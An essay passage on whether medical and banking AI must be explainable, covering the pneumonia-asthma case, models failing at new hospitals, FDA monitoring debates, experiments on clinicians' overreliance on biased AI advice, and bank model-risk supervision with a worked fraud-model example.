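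The third premise is that less accurate tools harm patients. If an opaque model finds 90 out of 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss five more. London concludes that a blanket rule requiring medical AI to be explainable is unfounded and could lead to deaths, and that regulators should ask for demonstrated accuracy instead.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of this debate, presents both London's argument and the reply that drug trial results usually carry over to patients elsewhere, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on local scanners, record-keeping and patients. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*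 (2025) suggests that a radiography machine is a better comparison, because only specialists may operate one and they have to understand how it can go wrong.

London's argument also supports stronger testing than American law requires of AI devices, and than most of them now undergo. Lithium has been tested in randomized trials, but an AI device can reach the market through a comparison with an earlier device.

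Accuracy also can't settle every medical decision. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) replies to London that when a hospital uses AI to allocate scarce resources, fair procedure requires an explanation. Like a refused borrower, a patient whom the software ranks below someone else for the last intensive care bed has lost something to another person and may want to dispute the reason. But when software looks for a tumor on her scan, she and the hospital both want the right answer, and a biopsy can often check it. London's argument is therefore much stronger for diagnosis than for rationing.

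### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque medical AI using reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without knowing how thermometers work. In the same way, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's diagnosis if evidence from outside the model, such as test results and the model's record in earlier use, shows that it is reliable.

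They also argue that explaining a model only shifts the problem to the explanation. Suppose an opaque model classifies a mole as cancerous, and a second program reports that it did so because of the mole's size, shape and color. The doctor has no reason to believe the report unless she understands how the second program works, and that program may be just as opaque as the first. Adding a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

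This is a good reason not to accept an explanation on trust, but a reliabilist can't use it to dismiss explanations in general. If testing can justify trust in an opaque diagnosis, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation. Selbæk and Hammer's method tests an explanation by checking whether it can be used to rebuild the model's predictions. An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem, because the doctor can read the points table without a second program.

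Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but isn't enough to justify acting on it. A model might correctly predict that chemotherapy will shrink a frail patient's tumor, but the patient might still prefer to spend her remaining months at home. She and her doctor have to weigh the result against what she wants.

Someone also has to decide how reliable a tool must be. Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, as "highly accurate", although it was right only about two-thirds of the time in the Florida data. A regulator that relies on performance needs a reliability figure for each use and needs to know which patients the figure comes from.

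### Explanations that reassure too much

Other critics worry that explanations can make medical AI less safe. The philosopher and lawyer Boris Babic and his colleagues warned about explainable AI in the journal *Science* in 2021. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they are concerned about post-hoc explanations, where a black-box model still makes the decision and a simpler function only imitates its outputs.

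The danger is that a doctor who reads the simpler function may think she has learned why the software recommended surgery, when she has seen only reasons that would often lead to the same recommendation. Babic told Proto (2021), a medical magazine, that he found explaining a black box this way more worrying than building interpretable models, which in some situations might perform as well or better. The warning is therefore compatible with Rudin's proposal to prefer interpretable models when they perform equally well.

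In the same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument about heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. A bright patch on a chest X-ray might cover a shadow on the lung, the edge of the heart and a wire, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered. The three researchers argued that people fill this gap with their own assumptions. A radiologist who sees the shadow will tend to assume that the model responded to it too, so the map may reassure her even if the model responded to the wire. They concluded that current explanation methods can't justify trust in individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust.

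*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) reports that professionals seem to become less able to spot and correct major errors when they use models that emphasize explainability. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, by contrast, argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system, work with it more accurately and justify their decisions. Both papers make predictions about how clinicians behave, which experiments can test.

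### Asthma and the risk of death

The best-known case for interpretability in medicine comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a separate program learned readable rules from the same data, including the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

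Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where their death rate fell below that of other patients. The rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die therefore described the records correctly. But if hospitals had used it to decide whom to send home, they would have taken away the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

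The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not know what other such patterns the network contained, so they chose a simpler, less accurate model.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an interpretable model similar to the explainable boosting machines described earlier. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. The asthma effect was a visible term that lowered the score, so a doctor could object to it and the researchers could change it.

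Validation at the same hospital would probably not have caught the mistake. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, all in intensive care, and 50 of them died. Among its other pneumonia patients, 11 per cent died. A model trained on these records gives the asthmatic patients a 5 per cent risk. The developers then test it on another 1,000 asthmatic patients from the same hospital, of whom about 50 die, so the prediction looks excellent. Removing asthma from the model would lower its test score. But if the hospital starts sending these patients home and 15 per cent of them die, it will lose 150 of the next 1,000 instead of 50.

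More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the records contain no asthmatic patients who went home. A trial comparing hospitals that used the model with hospitals that didn't could reveal the harm, as could monitoring the model in use, but only after patients had started to die. Reading the rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

A defender of London's view can rightly reply that the model accurately predicted who would die under the hospital's usual care, and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question, who would be safe at home. A regulator that demanded evidence for that specific use would have rejected it. This is a good reason for the FDA to examine a product's intended use. But somebody first has to notice that the two questions have different answers, and in this case people noticed because one of the models was readable.

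Interpretability has limits here too. The rule looked suspicious only because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule about a blood test they had no firm views on. Correcting the model is also harder than spotting the error. If the researchers set the asthma term to zero, the model predicts the same risk for an asthmatic patient as for anyone else with the same results, which still understates her risk if she doesn't receive intensive care.

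The example therefore supports using both safeguards. Developers of a model that will change who gets treatment should inspect what it has learned before they test it on patients, using an interpretable model trained on the same data if necessary. This doesn't require an explanation for each patient, and the hospital could still use the opaque model if it proved more accurate and the inspection found nothing alarming.

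### Passing in one hospital and failing in the next

A model can also perform well where its developers tested it and badly elsewhere. Lukas (2026) writes in *Epistemic Compression* that researchers built hundreds of tools to diagnose COVID-19 during the pandemic, but few performed well in robust tests on outside data. Some had learned to recognize hospital tags, patient-position markers, or the word "portable" on an X-ray. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word is a useful clue in one hospital's files but wouldn't help in a hospital that X-rayed everyone at the bedside.

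A widely used sepsis warning system from Epic, a medical records software company, had a similar problem. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases among patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

Performance can change even if the model works in exactly the same way. Let *s* be the share of sick patients whom it flags, *f* the share of healthy patients whom it flags by mistake, and *p* the share of patients who are sick. The chance that a flagged patient is really sick is

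*sp* / ( *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) ).

Suppose *s* is 90 per cent and *f* is 10 per cent. In a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, half of the flagged patients have it. In a screening program where one person in a hundred has cancer, only one flagged patient in twelve does. A doctor who moves from the clinic to the screening program and trusts the flags as much as before will send many healthy people for biopsies.

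Models also get worse over time. Lukas used records from 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019 to compare how well a neural network and a simple formula based on measurements chosen by experts predicted which patients would die. The score was how often each gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The neural network's score fell from 0.954 on its training data to 0.760 on later patients. The simple formula's score went from 0.733 to 0.739, dipping to 0.716 in between.

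Lukas takes this as evidence for using simple models in settings that change. But the neural network still scored slightly higher than the formula on the later patients. Changes in medicine also don't account for all of its fall. Its starting score was inflated, because a model with many adjustable parts can partly memorize the cases it learns from. The safer conclusion is that a hospital shouldn't expect a model to stay as accurate as it was on the developer's own data, and that the drop can be much larger for a complex model.

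Explanations can help with some of these failures. A developer who saw heat maps highlight the word "portable" on one X-ray after another would know that something was wrong, even if the heat map was useless to a doctor looking at a single patient. But heat maps wouldn't show that the disease is rarer at another hospital, or that a new scanner has made the model less accurate. Hospitals can find that out only by comparing the model's predictions with their own patients' outcomes.

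### What monitoring has to do

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition, on behalf of the software company Harrison.ai, to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a similar product cleared and planned to monitor the new one after it went on sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring among the FDA's concerns. A Federal Register notice on exempting these devices followed on 16 September, according to the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026).

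The FDA's refusal letter contains some of the best evidence for testing devices before sale. The agency reviewed every device it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it had put all of the applications on hold at some point, each partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar device on the market, so experience did not guarantee a sound test.

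The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device got worse, since they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed. When software flags an area on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. If it misses a cancer, she may not find out until the patient becomes ill.

A hospital therefore has to follow up on patients whom the software cleared as well as those it flagged, and it may have too few cases to learn much alone. If a model is meant to find 90 per cent of cancers and a small hospital sees 20 cancers a year, the hospital should expect two misses a year, or four if the detection rate drops to 80 per cent. But a model that still finds 90 per cent would miss four or more in about 13 per cent of years by chance. If ten such hospitals pooled their records, they would expect 20 misses a year at the 90 per cent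 rate and 40 at the 80 per cent rate, and such a difference would almost never arise by chance.

Monitoring can also repeat the asthma mistake. If software warns that a patient will probably die and intensive care saves her, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records would rate patients like her as low risk. The hospital should therefore record what treatment followed each warning, so that the developer can account for it.

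A hospital that wants to rely on an opaque model should first run it on its own patients, without showing doctors the results, and compare its predictions with what happens. After that, someone independent of the model's maker should collect results from many hospitals, broken down by patient group and type of scanner. The maker and the regulator should also agree in advance how far performance may fall before hospitals stop using the model, because otherwise each bad quarter will look like an exception.

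American law doesn't yet require all this. The FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely unchanged afterward, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since 2022, a maker has been able to submit a plan for future changes, including how it will assess them, and then make those changes without a new application. But a plan for changes to the software doesn't cover changes in the hospital around it. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes possible ways to monitor them in proportion to risk, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

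### What patients are told

FDA authorisation doesn't entitle a patient to an explanation of an AI result. She can look up a device on the agency's public list, and in 2025 the FDA said on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that it planned to tag devices containing large language models so that doctors and patients could recognise them. The list and the tags would help her only if she knew which device the hospital had used.

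Some states also require disclosure of the use of AI. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Neither requirement gives the patient a reason for her diagnosis. Colorado's new law exempts most health-care organisations. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers software for emergency triage, because Annex III lists it, but not diagnostic devices in general.

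Notice alone is little help to a patient deciding whether to have surgery. A doctor who relies on software that nobody can explain should say so and tell the patient how often the software is wrong for people like her, whether the hospital has checked it locally, and what other evidence supports the diagnosis. A woman flagged in the screening program described above should hear that eleven out of twelve people with the same flag do not have cancer. She can use that to decide about a biopsy, and the doctor can tell her without knowing why the software flagged her scan.

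## An experiment: do explanations help clinicians catch AI errors?

Doctors who rely on software are supposed to notice when it is wrong. The FDA exempts some products on the assumption that doctors can do this if they can review the basis for a recommendation. In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* that tested a similar assumption. They gave clinicians advice from AI models, some of them badly biased, and measured whether explanations kept the biased models from making the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

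### Diagnosing patients with biased AI

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They worked in 13 states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary of the study. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

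Clinicians saw two of the cases without AI advice, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The explanation was a heat map of the X-ray.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat map pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

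Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0 per cent of their assessments. The changes in the table for each condition come from McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct assessments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 730 |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 759 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 774 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 617 |
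| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | 639 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps reversed only about a fifth of the loss. That improvement, 2.3 points before rounding, wasn't statistically significant, so the heat maps may not have protected the clinicians at all. But they don't seem to have caused the additional harm that some critics of medical explanations would have predicted.

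A hospital could easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose the software works well for most patients but is biased for the 15 per cent who are over 80, and doctors respond as they did in the experiment. With heat maps, the doctors' accuracy would rise by 4.4 points for younger patients and fall by 9.1 for older ones. Overall accuracy would rise by about 2.4 points, and the hospital's managers might conclude that the doctors were using the software well.

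Nearly 67 per cent of the participants didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. This helps explain why the heat maps failed. A doctor who saw the bones highlighted would have had to work out that the model was inferring the patient's age from them and treating age as evidence of pneumonia. She was unlikely to do that if she didn't know that models could be biased.

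### Laws that rely on a human check

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, but that nobody had established whether they do. Her team concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a "backstop against flawed AI".

Several of the laws in earlier sections rely on people to catch AI errors, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, and Colorado's provision for human review. In the experiment, trained professionals who saw an explanation still lost nine points of accuracy. A recruiter with 300 applications to read will probably do no better. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) makes a similar argument about lawyers and judges, warning that the AI Act's guarantees of oversight could remain "largely formal" unless people have an effective way to scrutinize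 what a system produces.

The experiment doesn't show that human oversight is useless. The clinicians worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment worked. Each clinician saw only six AI predictions and so had little chance to notice that the model rated pneumonia as likely in every patient over 80. But real products may have subtler faults than the ones the researchers built in.

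The experiment also tested only one type of explanation on one task. The researchers suggested that images may be a poor way to describe what a model is doing, that text might work better, and that clinicians might need more training. The experiment also doesn't directly test the FDA's exemption, which doesn't cover software that analyzes X-rays. We need experiments on other kinds of explanations to find out whether the problem lies with heat maps or with explanations in general.

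### When people can see the whole model

Users of an inherently interpretable model don't have to decode a heat map, because they can see exactly how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether this helps people catch mistakes. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula along with its prediction, and others saw the same prediction without the formula.

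The simplest formula used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom. This worked well for ordinary apartments. But the researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which hardly anyone would want.

People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw a formula stayed closer to the absurdly high price than those who didn't. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 participants and prices typical of the whole country. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people estimated prices better without a model.

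The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the formula again did worse if they got no warning. The warning essentially eliminated this difference, and people who saw it corrected the price more whether or not they could see the formula.

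These participants weren't property experts, and they earned a flat fee however accurate they were, so they had little reason to study the formula. The researchers did study it and saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, which is why they invented the three-bathroom apartment. As in the asthma case, a readable model can help a developer or regulator who has time to look for faults, even if it doesn't help someone who has many cases to decide.

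### Agreement is not the same as accuracy

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that several of these studies were flawed because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent and the two together 74.6 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if they had stopped judging its advice for themselves.

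A short calculation shows how this happens. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of its correct advice that the user accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong advice that she accepts. If there are only two possible answers, her accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, and a clinician accepts 90 per cent of its correct advice and half of its wrong advice. She will be right in 83.6 per cent of cases. If an explanation makes her 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, correct or wrong, her accuracy rises to 87.0 per cent. This would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy, although she now catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

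Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they were right 89 per cent of the time when the AI showed its confidence score, and 88 per cent when it also explained its answer. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

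Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a researcher made no significant difference. The team also tried giving the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its advice less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. In a sample of 409 written comments, 29 participants said they used the explanations to skim the text faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

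The exception was the book reviews, where explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate than the confidence score alone did on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to be careful.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer experiment, in which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants followed correct advice in 67.8 per cent of cases with the plainest display of advice and 77.4 per cent with the richest. But the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 per cent. Overall, the share of correct responses rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the overall increase would have been less than one percentage point.

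They would have scored even higher, 75 per cent, by always agreeing with the AI. This is awkward for laws that require human oversight, because an overseer can score well by approving everything while adding nothing to the AI's decisions.

### Mazes with the route marked

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that trusting AI too much is avoidable. People accept wrong answers when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, so an explanation should help if it makes checking easy enough.

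Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent suggested an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted the route there. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced these mistakes in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a marked line crosses a wall is much quicker. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were so tedious to follow.

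The researchers then made the mistakes as obvious as they could by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, so the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people will reject an answer when they can see it is wrong.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the right answer is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. The same reasoning suggests that oversight will get weaker as AI improves. If the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, the check is worth half a cent even at the higher rate, and a busy person may reasonably skip it. In a hospital, though, the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed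 error, so the doctor's own incentives to check may be too weak.

Mazes are an unusually favorable case for explanations. The highlighted route is enough to check the answer, because an exit is correct if the route reaches it without crossing a wall. A heat map or SHAP value can only show a doctor that the model gave great weight to a patch of lung, and that patch could be a good reason for one diagnosis and a bad reason for another. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and that they used perfect explanations and a low-stakes task.

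### Newer trials and reviews

Newer research gives more reason to think that AI advice helps clinicians on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial from the same year in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. The paper also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians who used language models outperformed those who didn't on several measures, though the results varied a lot and the risk of bias was substantial.

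Some reviews are more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that 23 of 34 studies measuring clinicians' decisions reported better diagnostic performance, and four reported no significant change. In one example, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent with explanations that showed similar cases. These results are encouraging, but average performance can improve because clinicians agree more often with a good model, even if they catch no more of its errors. Explanations also increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, which is useful only if the model's advice is reliable.

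A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations didn't change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that participants found out the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74.

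When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, although the plausible range ran from 0.18 below to 0.48 above. People may need to see how often convincing explanations are wrong before they can use explanations sensibly.

This idea is promising, but none of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows why a comparison group matters. Their participants did get feedback, and the teams that saw explanations outperformed both the people and the AI alone. But so did the teams that saw only a confidence score, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations. Feedback is also hard to arrange in medicine, where missed cancers can take a long time to discover.

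Language models can now explain their answers in fluent prose and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

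The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The sources were a useful guide to whether the system was right. It correctly answered 92.9 per cent of the questions for which most of the physicians who rated them found at least one source supportive, and 65.8 per cent of the others.

Physicians who had been right at first were more likely to abandon their answer when they thought a source supported the system's wrong one. Of those who thought no source supported it, 23 out of 25 kept their answer, compared with only 8 out of 23 of those who thought one did. These numbers are small, and the study doesn't show that the sources caused the difference. Physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its sources as supportive. Still, citations seem to be persuasive partly because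 they are usually a good sign, which makes them dangerous when they appear to support a wrong answer.

The newer studies therefore make AI advice look more useful than the *JAMA* experiment did, but they don't show that people have become good at catching its mistakes. Explanations from language models seem to raise the same problem as heat maps and highlighted words.

### Explanations that people can check

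The maze experiments suggest that an explanation must meet three conditions to help people catch an error. It must make a claim they can check against something other than the model, the claim must look wrong when the answer is wrong, and checking it must take much less effort than redoing the task. A line drawn through a wall of the maze meets all three conditions. So does a credit refusal that cites a debt the applicant has already paid, because she can check her own records.

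A heat map usually doesn't help a doctor catch errors, because she has no independent record of which parts of the image the model should rely on. A fluent argument for a diagnosis doesn't help either if the system could write an equally good one for the wrong diagnosis. Citations can help, because a doctor can open the source and check that it exists and recommends the treatment. But she also has to check that it applies to her patient. Otherwise, the citation has persuaded her without showing that the treatment is right for that patient.

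How an organisation presents the advice also matters. Asking users for their own judgment before showing them the AI's and warning them about unusual cases both seemed to help in the apartment experiments, and neither requires explaining the model.

A regulator that relies on human review should ask for evidence that reviewers can catch the AI's errors. The developer could give typical users a set of cases in which some of the AI's advice is known to be wrong, show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the users, and report how much of the correct and wrong advice each group accepted. If users who see the explanations accept more of both, the explanations are increasing their trust in the AI without helping them spot its errors. Explanations should count as a safeguard only if users who see them accept less of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the correct advice.

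## Bank supervision: allowing less explainable models with other safeguards

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block and how much capital to hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Before trusting these models, bank supervisors want to know whether the assumptions make sense, whether the models will still work in a recession, and whether anyone at the bank would notice if they stopped working. Supervisors learn little about this from the reasons a bank gives one refused applicant.

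### The American guidance, old and new

From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance on this subject was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It described three parts of validation. A bank examines a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions suit the job. It monitors the model in use, in case customers or markets change. Finally, it compares the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge" by experts independent enough to criticize the model and senior enough to get it changed.

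On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps all four ideas but applies them more loosely. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it takes extra care. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

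The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC announced that the three agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that regulators were questioning banks about AI but weren't yet telling them what to do.

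### Where an opaque model causes trouble

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part of validation for an opaque model. If a points table adds 40 points for a clean payment history, a reviewer can ask why it isn't 20 and look at the data, but a neural network with 500 inputs has no such number to question. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies accept that for some models, using interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design.

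The bank then depends more on outcomes analysis, which works only after the outcomes are known. Suppose a bank builds a credit model on data from five years of low unemployment. The predictions look accurate until a recession starts, and by then the bank has made the loans. A reviewer who could read the model might have noticed earlier that it treated temporary work as no riskier than a permanent job. Comparing the model with others wouldn't help if their developers had used data from the same five years.

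Models from outside suppliers are harder to explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it involved third-party models. Supervisors disagree about what to do in such cases. Japan's supervisor lets a firm validate a supplier's model on the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

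### A waiver for models that perform better

Pérez-Cruz and his colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises financial supervisors. Like the researchers in earlier sections, they find that explanations can be inaccurate or misleading and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They add that an explanation may change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider group of customers.

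They also find it ironic that the existing rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. Banks must apply the strictest controls to their riskiest models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating.

Their first, modest suggestion is that a developer who wants to use a complex model should have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under a variety of conditions. This resembles Rudin's reporting rule, although here the supervisor would see the comparison.

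Their second suggestion goes further. Supervisors could allow a complex model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results
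- continuous monitoring of its output
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if a flaw appears, where the bank's safety or its customers' interests are at stake.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's required capital, because a bank gains if its model understates risk. They suggest limiting such models to certain types of lending or setting a stricter output floor. A floor stops a bank's own model from cutting its requirement too far below the result of the regulator's standard method, which limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody finds out what was wrong with it. If the standard method requires $10 billion and the bank's model calculates $6 billion, the bank needs at least $7.25 billion under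 the 72.5 per cent floor in the international Basel III rules. A floor of 85 per cent for opaque models would raise that to $8.5 billion.

One of their examples of existing practice is a 2021 booklet in which the OCC expected banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The agency rescinded the booklet in April 2026, and the new guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one option.

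### A fraud model under these conditions

A hypothetical bank handles 10 million card payments a month, 10,000 of them fraudulent. Its current model is a readable list of rules that catches 6,000 of the frauds and wrongly blocks 40,000 genuine payments. A neural network would catch 7,500 frauds and still block 40,000 genuine payments. The supervisor has to decide whether to let the bank switch.

The gain is large, and with this many cases it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the supervisor should also ask for results on kinds of fraud that are new to both models. If the neural network catches 35 per cent of cases of a new scam and the rules catch 40 per cent, the network is no longer clearly better, and the bank might have to keep both running.

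The condition about a limited shortfall is harder to apply, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't say how to measure the shortfall. The bank might know which inputs usually matter but find that two explanation methods give different main reasons for one in five blocked payments. A supervisor could set a test. For example, changing the factors the bank names as the reasons for a block should reverse the decision in at least 95 per cent of cases.

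Monitoring works well here because customers soon tell the bank if it has blocked a genuine payment or allowed a fraudulent one. A circuit breaker that automatically returns the bank to its old rules is also practical. The new model would block about 1,580 payments a day, so the breaker could be set to trip if the number passed 3,000. However, if the model started blocking every transfer to one small country, adding 60 blocks a day, the total would rise by less than 4 per cent. The breaker would not trip, and the families waiting for the money would not receive it. The bank would therefore need separate alarms for separate groups of customers.

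Human oversight should count for less than the other safeguards because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice. An employee who sees only the model's score will probably confirm most decisions to block a payment. She can help more by taking calls from customers, who know whether they made the payment.

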